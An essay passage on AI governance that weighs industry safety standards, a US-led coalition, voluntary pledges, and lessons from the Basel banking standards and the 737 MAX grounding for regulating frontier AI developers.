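The main proposed remedy is to bind all competitors at once, so that none loses customers by being careful. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic think shared industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom". Shared practices would help if every serious competitor followed them, but 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers weren't expected to join the Standards Authority's first round of evaluations. A law could cover them too. The SAFE AI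 Act would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of the work.

Such a law still wouldn't bind a laboratory in China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in June, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules, and that Amodei wanted to exclude China from cooperation on chips and access to frontier models. A coalition could stop its members from undercutting each other. If it also controlled most of the advanced chips, its members might have a long enough lead to give up some of it for safety. But competition with China would still be a reason to hurry, and companies would cite it when asking for exceptions.

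Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments and civil society help write the coalition's standards. That would make the standards less dependent on the companies, though it wouldn't slow a rival outside the coalition. Further voluntary pledges do less to reduce that dependence. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes ten principles that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others accepted in December, after a meeting with King Charles III. Three of these four companies are also planning the Standards Authority, and all four had already signed the White House accord.

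Common rules can lead many countries to make the same mistake. Governments agreed on the first Basel standards partly because American and British banks complained that Japanese banks could lend more cheaply by holding less capital. The standards made competition fairer, but they also encouraged banks in many countries to treat the same assets as safe. An AI coalition could reduce this risk by giving every developer the same duties while letting each country design its own tests and keep some of them secret from the other countries.

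Separate national regulators can also correct each other. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and Europe the day after, while the FAA was still defending it. The FAA grounded it on the third day. The European Commission could order an American model off the European market while US regulators hesitated, but it couldn't stop the company from training the next one in the United States.
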